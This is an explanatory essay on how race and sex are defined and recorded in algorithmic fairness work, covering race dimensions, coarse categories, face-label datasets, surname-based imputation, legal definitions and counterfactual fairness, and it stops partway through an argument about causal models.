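How someone defines a group affects what evidence they would use to check data about it. A tick-box question about race records how people classify themselves. Someone who thinks race is ancestry would want to compare the answers with family records, while Haslanger, who defines race by subordination and privilege, would want evidence of how others treat the respondents. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of a contested concept they are using, but don't require everyone to agree on one before measuring it.

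Whether a measure of race counts as reliable depends on what race is taken to be. Survey research by Saperstein and Penner found that people who rise in social position may be more likely to "lighten" their race in later answers, and that people who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" it. At least one of a person's two answers is wrong if race is an inherent trait, but both might be right if social position is part of race. Jacobs and Wallach note that an unstable measurement sometimes reflects a real change; for example, most adults get shorter as they age.

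### Six ways to record a person's race

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) argues that "race" covers several variables, or dimensions, which can have different values for the same person and are linked to different outcomes. The paper adapts its list of dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

| Dimension | Usual way of recording it | Examples of what it may suit |
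|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| Observed race, after interaction | Interviewer's judgement after a conversation | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
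| Phenotype | Ratings of skin colour, hair and facial features | Discrimination, health care |

They conclude that a study's purpose should decide which dimension it uses, and that the wrong dimension can misrepresent a disparity or make it look smaller than it is. This could happen in the constructed example of 100 applicants, where the hiring gap was 10 points by self-identification and 28 by observation.

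Datasets often come without documentation of which dimension they contain. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, both sides used race labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, a journalist who analysed the data, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police records may rely on what defendants say, on other state records or on an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver reports that one person's race can vary between records in a single jurisdiction.

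Combined datasets may also record the same group in different ways. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses NSDUH, a survey in which people report their own race and ethnicity, and Neulaw, a collection of court records. It is unclear whether the defendants in Neulaw reported their own race, and the database's creator estimated which of them were of Hispanic descent. A researcher who compares Hispanic people's behaviour in the survey with their treatment in the courts may therefore be comparing two somewhat different groups.

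Hanna and colleagues' advice is sound, but a purpose such as "studying discrimination" is too broad to determine how to record race. A recruiter who reads CVs may guess race from names, while one who conducts interviews also sees faces and hears accents. The relevant perception is that of the person making the decision, and a survey interviewer may perceive the same applicant differently.

They also argue that race is a relation between people that institutions create and maintain, and object that fairness research treats it as a fixed attribute of individuals. Recording more dimensions of race doesn't establish that it is such a relation. Someone who thinks race is ancestry could accept every row of the table and describe most of them as people's beliefs about race. A researcher can also use a single column without thinking that race is fixed. But the table does give researchers a reason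 not to use one race column for every purpose.

### How broad the categories are

A dataset can also record the right dimension in categories that are too broad. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) documents this problem in scores that estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to die or need intensive care. Coarse race data groups patients of Chinese and Indian descent together as "Asian", while finer data separates them.

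Recording patients only as Asian can hide differences within that group. Suppose 100 patients of Chinese descent and 100 of Indian descent need intensive care, and a risk score identifies 90 of the patients of Chinese descent and 60 of those of Indian descent. Its detection rate for Asian patients is 75%. If the rate for white patients is also 75%, the score passes a test that compares detection rates by race, although it misses four times as many patients of Indian descent as of Chinese descent.

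Researchers still use coarse groups. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimates the risk of death at which a hospital admits a patient to intensive care. The estimated threshold is 6.4% for Asian patients, 4.7% for white patients, 3.9% for Black patients and 3.7% for Hispanic patients. This suggests that Asian patients have to be sicker to be admitted. But a single figure for all Asian patients can't show whether this is equally true of each group within the category. The analysis also leaves out Native American patients, because there were too few, and patients recorded as "Other", because the label was too vague.

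Local practice influences how finely researchers divide people. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) uses emergency department records from the United States and Singapore. It groups the American patients as Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and others, and the Singaporean patients as Chinese, Indian, Malay and others. A Chinese patient and an Indian patient would both count as Asian in the American analysis but would be in separate groups in the Singaporean one. Each scheme may suit its own country, but a finding of "no racial disparity" would mean different things in the two analyses.

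Finer categories contain fewer people, so the estimates for each are noisier. If the hospital has only five patients of Nepali descent who need intensive care, missing one more of them lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers can keep the detailed records and combine groups when needed, but they can't recover detail that nobody recorded.

### What software learned from labelled faces

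Two datasets can also use the same category names for different groups of people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four photo collections that researchers used to test face recognition software for racial bias. All four had labels equivalent to Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. People had assigned most of these labels by looking at the faces.

Khan and Fu trained an image classifier on each collection to predict its labels, so that each classifier approximated the labellers' rules. They then compared the classifiers on the same photographs. The classifier trained on the BFW collection matched 90% of BFW's labels on faces it had not seen, but only 64% of the labels in the FairFace collection. Each of the four classifiers matched between 72% and 81% of the labels on average across the other three collections.

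The disagreements could have come from differences between the photographs, so Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four collections, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the classifiers trained on different collections did, even though each had much less training data. Khan and Fu infer that the collections use different rules for assigning race. That is plausible, but photographs in one collection may also share sources and styles, which could make its classifiers agree for reasons unrelated to race.

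Agreement also varied by category. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white.

Khan and Fu suspected that "Black" only appeared to be the best-measured category because the collections contained a narrow range of Black faces. To check, they gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian ones, 0.96 for Korean but 0.47 for Filipino, and 0.94 for Icelandic but 0.49 for Sardinian. With only 27 to 49 photographs per group, the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large. They suggest that labels can be consistent because they fit a stereotype, which would make them reliable but not valid. A company that tested its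 software on such a collection might find equal accuracy for Black and white faces and learn little about its accuracy for Ethiopians.

A better classifier than those of 2021 wouldn't solve this problem, because it would reproduce the labellers' rules, including the stereotypes, more exactly.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Many organisations have no race labels for most of the people they serve. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), compare three ways to get them. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels, but many don't answer. Paying others to label photographs or documents fills more of the gaps but costs more and produces more mistakes. Imputation (estimating the missing values statistically) is cheap and easy to apply to millions of people but has the greatest risk of error.

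A common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two census tables, one giving the racial make-up of people with each common surname and the other showing where members of each racial group live. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

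Suppose there are only two groups, a and b, and that 60% of people with a certain person's surname belong to a and 40% to b. One in a thousand members of a lives in that person's area, compared with four in a thousand members of b. Multiplying these figures gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for a and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for b. Dividing each product by their sum gives the person a 27% probability of belonging to a and a 73% probability of belonging to b. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is probably false.

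The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race in 2013 to look for discrimination in car loans. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now runs at LinkedIn, where only about 6% of US members have reported their race. The system combines BISG estimates of race with these reports. To protect privacy, it randomly changes about 5% of the reports and encrypts the data, so that neither of the two teams involved sees a member's name, race estimate and test results together.

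The system never assigns a member to one race. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to the estimated probability of belonging to it. If pᵢⱼ is person i's probability of belonging to group j, and vᵢ is the value of interest, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the estimate for group j is

(p₁ⱼv₁ + p₂ⱼv₂ + …) ÷ (p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + …)

These weights can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and a company interviews 60 people from group a and 40 from group b. BISG gives every person an 80% probability of belonging to the correct group. The estimate for a is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and the estimate for b is 44%. The estimated gap is 12 points, although the real gap is 20. If every probability were 50%, the estimated gap would be zero.

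BISG can also make a gap in job seniority look larger than it is. It assigns a low probability of being Black to Black people who have surnames unusual for their group and live in mostly white areas. If these people hold more senior jobs on average than other Black people, they count for too little in the Black estimate, which may then be too low.

LinkedIn tested two systems, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them, and found no statistically significant racial disparities. The confidence intervals reflect sampling error but not errors in the race estimates, so this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. For the ranking test, LinkedIn also merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, because comparing six groups would have required much more data. Results for two of these groups could hide a disadvantage for the third.

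Using imputed race, Osoba and colleagues also estimate that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior jobs. They compare this with an earlier analysis of members who had reported their own race, which gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps between the groups are similar, at 1.4 and 1.2 points, but the self-reported percentages are more than 11 points higher. Because members who report their race differ from other members, the comparison can't show how much of that difference comes from imputation.

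BISG estimates group membership from surname and address, both of which people can change. A woman who takes her husband's surname may get a new estimate, but few theories of race imply that her race has changed. The method predicts which box a person would tick on the census, where people have classified themselves since 1960, so it is a better substitute for self-classification than for a recruiter's impression.

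### Valid measurements from illegitimate labels

Researchers also impute gender, often from first names or photographs. Critics object that this misgenders people, while other researchers use it to detect discrimination against women. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that both sides make valid points because they are answering different questions.

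Validity concerns whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, while legitimacy concerns whether a prediction deserves social authority. Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and by this standard they think every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree. They still allow an organisation to impute gender for some benefit, as long as it minimises the harm and could not reasonably get the benefit another way.

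In two of their examples, self-reported gender is a valid basis for measuring pay differences between women and men, but a less valid one for measuring how online recruiters treat candidates, because recruiters react to the gender they perceive. Labels imputed from candidates' online photographs could be valid for studying recruiters but invalid for studying pay. Recruiters would have to see those photographs, though. Dong and Wang note that a woman called Alex may seem to be a man on paper and a woman in person, so labels from photographs would be wrong for a study of CV screening.

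Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang argue that imputation can be used to measure traditional sexism but is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism.

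Suppose 490 women, 490 men and 20 nonbinary people apply for a job. The company interviews half of the women, half of the men and none of the nonbinary applicants. Software that recognises only two genders labels 10 nonbinary applicants as women and 10 as men. The measured interview rate is then 245 out of 500, or 49%, for both groups. An audit using these labels finds no gap, although the company interviewed none of the nonbinary applicants.

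But the boundary is less clear than the paper's main claim suggests. As Dong and Wang accept, recruiters may reject people who look gender-nonconforming, whatever their identity, and labels for perceived nonconformity could help to measure that. They also note that transgender women can face both kinds of sexism at once. Validity depends on whether the labels match the feature that people react to, which may be easier to achieve for traditional sexism but still possible for oppositional sexism.

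Legitimacy is more open to dispute. In one of Dong and Wang's case studies, researchers check whether an image generator depicts doctors mostly as men. The people in the images don't exist, so nobody can be misgendered, but Dong and Wang still count the predictions as partly illegitimate because they reinforce gender norms and categories. That may be a real harm, but it restricts self-determination only indirectly. Their criterion also prioritizes gender identity, which people who define the groups by anatomy would reject. They could still accept the validity argument, because under either definition a recruiter's reaction depends on what the recruiter perceives.

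For audits that use imputed gender, Dong and Wang recommend labeling it narrowly, for example as "perceived gender based on a résumé", and reporting results only for groups. They also suggest asking recruiters to classify the names or résumés, so that the training data reflects the perceptions the audit is about.

### Separate medical models for women and men

Medical researchers sometimes record sex to build separate prediction models for women and men. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) examine three examples from Alzheimer's research. They argue that such models can encourage sex essentialism by hiding scientific disagreement, obscuring social causes and reinforcing the division of sex into two categories.

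Suppose a model for women gives more weight to years of schooling than the model for men. The reason might be biological, or the women in the data might have grown up when girls left school earlier. The models would make the same predictions in both cases. But if a hospital presents them as a "female" and a "male" algorithm, doctors may assume that biology explains the difference. Ichikawa and colleagues find that people are likely to interpret models this way even when the developers intend no claim about causes.

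Their argument is about how people interpret the models. The calculation itself needs only a column with two values. Separate models could still predict better for both groups, so the argument doesn't show that they are always a mistake. But it gives developers a reason to test whether schooling, occupation or hormone levels could replace the sex column.

### Definitions that come from the law

An organisation that has to report to a government may have little choice about its categories. In 1977 the US Office of Management and Budget set five racial and ethnic groups for federal data, and companies, schools and charities adopted them too. A 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. A 2024 revision added "Middle Eastern or North African" and merged the separate questions about race and ethnicity. Federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt it. When a company adopts the 2024 categories,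 some employees it used to count as white will move to the new category. Its measured promotion rate for white employees may then change even if it promotes the same people.

Legal definitions of sex have also changed what a column in a dataset has to record. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. A gender recognition certificate changes a person's legal sex for many other purposes, but not under that Act. The court said it was interpreting the Act, not settling what "woman" means in general. An employer can therefore follow the ruling without adopting a theory of gender, but it can't assume that its records use the Act's definition. Someone with a gender recognition certificate can get a new birth certificate, so even a birth certificate may not show a person's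 sex as the Act defines it.

The ruling also allows claims based on perception. A transgender woman can still claim sex discrimination if an employer treated her worse because it believed she was a woman. The same statute can therefore require evidence of a person's biological sex and evidence of what someone else believed it to be.

A January 2025 US executive order defined sex for federal agencies as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female", which a person has from conception. This is an inherent-trait definition, but not an essentialist one. The order required agencies to stop asking about gender identity on forms and to apply its definition to passports. Applicants could previously choose their passport marker, including an X. If payroll software copies sex from passports, one column can therefore mix entries that people chose with entries that officials assigned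 under the order's definition.

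## What does counterfactual fairness assume about group membership?

Once a company has decided how to record race or sex, it can compare how it treats different groups. A rejected applicant may also want to know whether the system would have made the same prediction if she had belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) turns this question into a fairness definition.

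### Infer, change, recompute

A system is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute in a causal model leaves the probability of each prediction the same. In symbols:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction she would get if the modeller set her group to a′ and recomputed everything that group membership affects. The equation must hold for every person, every prediction y and every group a′. It uses probabilities because a person's record may not fully reveal the background factors.

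A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same when the modeller changes everyone's group. Kusner and colleagues reject it because a system could pass while strongly discriminating against half the people and in favour of the other half.

Suppose a test score T depends on group membership, which is 0 or 1, and on background factors U:

T = 70 − 6A + U

An applicant with A = 1 scores 68. The calculation has three steps:

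1. Infer the background factors. Since 68 = 70 − 6 + U, her U is 4.
2. Change the group by setting A to 0.
3. Recompute the score, which is now 70 − 0 + 4 = 74.

If the company interviews everyone who scores at least 70, it rejects her but would have interviewed her if A had been 0, so its system is not counterfactually fair. A system that interviews everyone whose U is at least 0 is counterfactually fair, because her U is 4 whatever the value of A.

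To find U, the company has to compute T − 70 + 6A, which requires the group column. Fairness through unawareness forbids using that column. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a certain race, though they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges drivers of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer can avoid this by predicting accidents from both colour and race, because the race term cancels the effect of race on colour.

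### What the calculation took for granted

The worked example relied on several assumptions about the group:

- A = 0 describes a definite alternative for this applicant.
- Membership affects the score, and the score is not part of what membership is.
- The effect is six points for every applicant.
- Membership does not affect U.
- The equation for the score still holds after the modeller changes A.

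*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) questions the last of these assumptions, modularity, in the case of sex. The six-point effect of membership also needs support. A table of past scores can show that one group scores six points lower on average, but this difference equals the effect of membership only if the groups have the same average U.

None of these assumptions makes A an inherent trait. As with the statistical definitions, an analyst could run the same calculation on tenants and homeowners. U is closer to an inherent trait, because the applicant keeps it whichever group she is in. This can be a problem for a thick constructionist. If U includes the quality of the applicant's school, and attending certain schools is part of group membership, then U can't stay the same while A changes.

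Kusner and colleagues' definition changes a person's group, A, and holds constant only what does not causally depend on A. People often describe it as holding everything else constant. Kasirzadeh and Smart read the law-school example in Kusner and colleagues' paper this way, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a variant that keeps "all other factors fixed". If everything else did stay the same, the applicant who scored 68 would still have that score after her group changed, and a system that uses only the score would pass.

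*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) rejects the method of holding everything else the same for credit decisions, because features such as postcode and type of job are correlated with race and sex for historical reasons. It compares each person with someone from another group whose finances are similar, but does not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the first person as a member of the other group.

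### The law-school model

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and the LSAT, an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected all three measures, so no observed feature was safe to use.

"Counterfactual Fairness" presents two fair predictors. "Fair K" assumes that race, sex and an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge K, all affect earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. The predictor uses only an estimate of each student's K, inferred from the data. "Fair Add" predicts earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then uses the part of each that race and sex don't explain. This resembles finding U in the worked example.

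| Predictor | What it uses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Unexplained parts of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues then used the knowledge model to generate students with a different race or sex. The predictions of the full and unaware systems changed with race but hardly with sex. The fitted model gave women and men the same weight for LSAT scores (1.1) and similar weights for earlier grades (1.06 and 0.93). The test assumed that the knowledge model was true, so it isn't evidence for the model.

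In the model, K has the same distribution for every race and sex. This is Friedler and colleagues' assumption that "we're all equal", applied to knowledge. Someone who thinks that segregated schools leave some students knowing less could accept this assumption only if K meant what a student would have known after equal schooling. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, says in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that such interpretations of hidden variables are mostly for teaching.

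### Is it just demographic parity?

Suppose that, in each group, half the applicants have a U of 4 and half have a U of −4. The scores are then 74 and 66 in group 0, and 68 and 60 in group 1. A company that interviews everyone with a U of 4 interviews half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. This holds for any prediction g(U) based only on U, provided that U is independent of A:

P(g(U) = y | A = a) = P(g(U) = y)

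The right-hand side does not mention the group, so every group has the same distribution of predictions.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two definitions are nearly equivalent. Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity relies on the background variables U being independent of the protected attribute A. They argue that U and A are independent because observed variables, by definition, do not cause background variables, and because nothing causes A in any of the causal models they know of.

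They also argue from parity to counterfactual fairness. They call the output of any system that satisfies parity an estimate of U, and define a new system that returns that estimate. Changing A doesn't change the estimate, so the new system is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number "U" does not make it a cause of anyone's score. His counterexample uses normal distributions, but the four scores above can show the same thing. In another possible world, people with a U of 4 score 74 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, while people with a U of −4 score 66 in group 0 and 68 in group 1. The table of scores is the same as before, and a company that interviews the people who scored 74 and 68 satisfies parity in both worlds. But in the new world, an applicant who scored 68 in group 1 would have scored 66 in group 0 and been rejected.

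No experiment could distinguish the two worlds, because nobody can observe the same applicant's score in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test. Under the original equation, an applicant who does well relative to one group would also have done well relative to the other. This is an assumption about how membership affects individuals, beyond any gap between the groups.

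Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start with a predictor and build a causal model of their choice, so their result can be read as showing that some causal model makes the predictor fair. Silva's reply is still the better guide to using the definition. If a company could choose its causal model to suit its system, an applicant could learn nothing from a passed test about what would have happened to her had she belonged to a different group.

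Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity either. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) draws a diagram in which birthplace influences both a defendant's race and a score for the risk of reoffending. Suppose a company interviews everyone born in the north of a country, where 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 were born. Changing an applicant's group in the model doesn't change where she was born, so the company satisfies counterfactual fairness, but its interview rates of 70% and 30% violate parity.

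Kusner and colleagues anticipated cases like this and say that if a person's race is protected and their mother's race is a cause of it, the mother's race should usually be protected too. Silva emphasises that the definition does not require this, and that choosing what to protect is a value judgement.

Treating A as having no causes therefore rules out a common cause of A and U, and parity depends on there being none. The assumption is fairly plausible for biological sex, since chance largely decides it at conception. It is less plausible for race, which depends on who a person's parents are. If race is ancestry, even an arrow from the mother's race to the child's may be a mistake, because the mother's ancestry is then part of the child's race and not a separate cause of it.

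The way people enter a dataset can also make A and U dependent. If a company has a reputation for treating women badly, perhaps only unusually strong women apply. The women in its data would then have a higher average U than the men, even if the sexes do not differ in the population.

### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

Counterfactual fairness counts every way in which A affects a prediction, but sometimes only part of the effect seems unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Peter Bickel and others examined each department separately and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder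 to get into.

Two invented departments can reproduce these rates. The easier one admits 60% of its applicants and the harder one 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 37.5% of women apply to the easier department, the university admits 44% of men and 35% of women.

The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission and another route that runs from sex to department to admission. The direct effect is what changes if the committee treats women as men but the women apply to the same departments. For each department, the analyst subtracts the men's admission rate from the women's and multiplies the difference by the share of women who apply there:

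direct effect = Σ [P(admitted | woman, d) − P(admitted | man, d)] × P(d | woman)

The sum over all departments d is zero in the invented case. The indirect effect is the change in women's admission rate if they chose departments as men do and the committee's behaviour stayed the same. Their rate would rise from 35% to 44%, so the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity in this model, so the committee's decisions fail the original definition. The appendix to Kusner and colleagues' paper gives a path-specific version, in which the modeller decides which routes from A are unfair, and variables on none of those routes keep their actual values. If the modeller judges the route through department to be fair, the committee's decisions satisfy this version.

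Kusner and colleagues consider that route acceptable if applicants control their choice of department, but Bickel and colleagues attributed the pattern to biases in society. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects could accept the same diagram and numbers and still call the route unfair.

A direct effect of zero can also hide discrimination. Suppose the easier department's admission rate is 10 points lower for women than for men and the harder one's is 6 points higher. Weighted by the share of women who apply to each department, these differences cancel out, since 0.375 × 10 = 0.625 × 6. Bhadane and colleagues note this possibility. They also recall the statistician William Kruskal's objection to Bickel that something unmeasured, such as preparation in mathematics, might influence both the choice of department and admission. If the women who apply to a demanding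 department are better prepared than the men, equal admission rates could conceal bias against them.

Direct and indirect effects can also cancel each other. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) give an example where one gender produces one unit less than the other but receives one unit more pay for the same output. Average pay is equal, even though the employer uses gender to set it. Silva replies to this example that counterfactual fairness is meant for designing predictions, not for judging salaries that an employer has already set.

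The Berkeley diagram uses one letter for two different changes. Judea Pearl, who developed this approach to causation, imagines the direct effect as women keeping their department preferences but changing the sex on their application forms. A change on a form could not affect which subjects a person grew up liking. To compute the indirect effect, the modeller has to imagine a much earlier change, perhaps in how parents and teachers treated the applicant. The formulas do not require the two changes to be the same, but people who add the two effects and call the total "the effect of sex" may assume they are.

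### Changing a name instead of a race

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, try to avoid the question of what it means to change a person's race. They consider interventions on race or gender hard to make sense of, especially for individuals, and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial. They therefore intervene on proxies, such as a person's name, appearance or the language spoken at home. A system exhibits no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value gives the same distribution of predictions:

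P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

Suppose P is 1 if an applicant has a name that people associate with a minority, and a former manager's rating is

rating = 80 − 3A − 5P + N

where N is background variation. A system that uses the rating alone violates the condition, because a change of name changes the rating by five points. A system that uses the rating plus 5P satisfies it. The three-point effect of A remains, because the condition concerns only what happens through the name.

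The company still needs to know A to estimate the effect of P. If 80% of people with minority names belong to the group and 20% of other people do, the average ratings of these two sets of people differ by 5 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.8 points. Adding 6.8 points to the ratings of people with minority names would overcorrect for the effect of the name.

Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two views of when the protected attribute A may influence a decision. The "benevolent" view allows the influence unless it passes through a proxy, which they define as a variable affected by A that the modeller chooses to call a proxy. The "skeptic" view allows it only through a "resolving variable", which the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. Department choice at Berkeley could be one. Both views therefore require someone to classify the variables. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot generally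 show whether a system meets the skeptic's condition, because two different causal diagrams can produce the same data.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) simplifies this further by neutralising the proxies in an application and checking whether the hiring system's decision changes. The audit requires access to the system but no causal model. It can show that the system reacted to a name, but if the name had already lowered a former manager's rating, the lower rating would remain in the application.

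### Where does a postcode belong?

Plečko and Bareinboim do not assume that A is unrelated to everything that comes before it. Their Standard Fairness Model sorts the variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute, A;
- mediators, W, which A may affect;
- confounders, Z, which A does not affect but which may share causes with A;
- the outcome, Y.

In this model, X denotes the protected attribute. The model's advantage is that the modeller doesn't have to draw every arrow within Z or W. Later work, such as *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), still uses it.

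For the COMPAS risk scores, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and previous offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. The tool was 9 percentage points more likely to rate non-white defendants as high risk. Part of this gap may be a direct effect of race, part an indirect effect through previous offences, and the rest spurious. If one racial group is younger on average and the tool gives young people higher scores, the groups' scores will differ, but changing a defendant's race would not change his age. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that spurious effects lie causally before the protected attribute, while direct and indirect effects come after it.

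The modeller has to decide which variables come before the protected attribute A in the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, a variable that A does not affect. But in an example about predicting crime, Kusner and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because housing was historically segregated.

These choices affect whether a system counts as counterfactually fair. If postcode is a confounder, a system that uses only postcode is counterfactually fair, even if its results differ greatly by race. If postcode is a mediator, the same system is generally not counterfactually fair. If postcode partly constitutes race, as it may on Paul Taylor's account, it is wrong to treat it as either, because changing the postcode may be part of changing the race.

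### What each definition needs settled

| Definition or measure | Which variables does A affect? | What stays fixed? | What does changing A mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Every effect on the system's inputs | Everything that A does not affect, including U | Belonging to another group, with all the effects that follow |
| Path-specific fairness | The same effects, and which routes are unfair | Also, variables that are on no unfair route | A change that acts only through the unfair routes |
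| Direct effect | Which variables lie between A and the decision | Those variables, such as department | A change in what the decision maker responds to |
| Proxy discrimination | Which variables are proxies, and what else A affects | A, and everything that the proxy does not affect | Nothing, because only the proxy changes |
| Spurious effect in the Standard Fairness Model | Which variables come before A and which after | Nothing, because the measure compares different people | Nothing, because it is not an effect of A |

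Agreeing on the method may still leave the details open. Jessica (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard*, quotes an example from Lily Hu, who asks who would be the white counterpart of Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average. The counterpart might have the same average, a 3.9 after an adjustment for the racial gap at Jamal's school, or a 3.82 at a nearby, mostly white school after an adjustment for the national gap. An employer that requires 3.8 would reject the first and accept the other two.

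*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) measures how many decisions switch when an analyst changes the protected attribute. The positive switch rate is the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable, and the negative switch rate is the share of favourable decisions that become unfavourable. An analyst who is unsure of the causal diagram could calculate both rates under several diagrams and report the range, to show how much the result depends on the diagram's arrows. But every diagram might still rely on the same doubtful idea of what the protected attribute is.

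Kusner and colleagues regard changing A, when A is race, as shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions. Each may be possible, although nobody could carry them all out together. The combination could include changes in neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others, so it need not treat race as an inherent trait. But the modeller has to list the interventions before deciding what else A affects.

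Treating group membership as an inherent trait does not shorten this list or make counterfactual fairness easier to satisfy. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) points out that if sex is a biological feature present from conception, almost every measurable variable comes after it. Years of experience, degree subject and test scores could all be effects of sex, and a hiring system that used any of them might fail. If A is instead the sex that a recruiter reads on an application form, none of those features depends on A, and the same system could pass.

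## Does a causal model of race or sex treat it as an inherent trait?

To test for counterfactual fairness, a modeller changes a person's group and recomputes everything that depends on it. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that this calculation, like any causal model that isolates an effect of sex or race, makes sense only if a group is a set of people who share an inherent trait. If they are right, a company that uses a causal definition of fairness has adopted, perhaps without noticing, a theory of sex that they consider false.

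### What modularity requires

Their argument depends on modularity, the assumption that one equation in a causal model can change while the others stay the same. The philosopher James Woodward uses modularity to test whether the equations represent distinct mechanisms.

Suppose two equations describe admissions at a university, where S is an applicant's sex, D is the department they apply to and Y is the decision. Leaving out the background variables, they are

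D = f(S)

Y = g(S, D)

Suppose also that 600 men and 200 women, all equally qualified, apply to study mathematics, and the department admits 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The controlled direct effect of sex in mathematics is the difference that sex makes to the admission rate when the modeller sets D to mathematics for everyone, which here is 10 percentage points.

Setting D overrides the first equation, so sex no longer influences which department people choose. By modularity, the second equation stays the same, so the department would still admit 50% of men and 40% of women.

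### The argument in five steps

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Isolating an effect of sex requires modularity.
2. Modularity requires sex to be distinct from its supposed effects. It must be able to exist, and to keep its meaning and its power to cause other things, when the modeller cuts its links to those effects.
3. Many of the supposed effects, such as the tendency of men and women to choose different subjects, are part of what makes sex the social status it is.
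4. A status cannot keep its meaning apart from what constitutes it.
5. Therefore sex as a social status does not fit the model. What does fit is "Sex-On-Its-Own", an inherent trait such as a person's anatomy.

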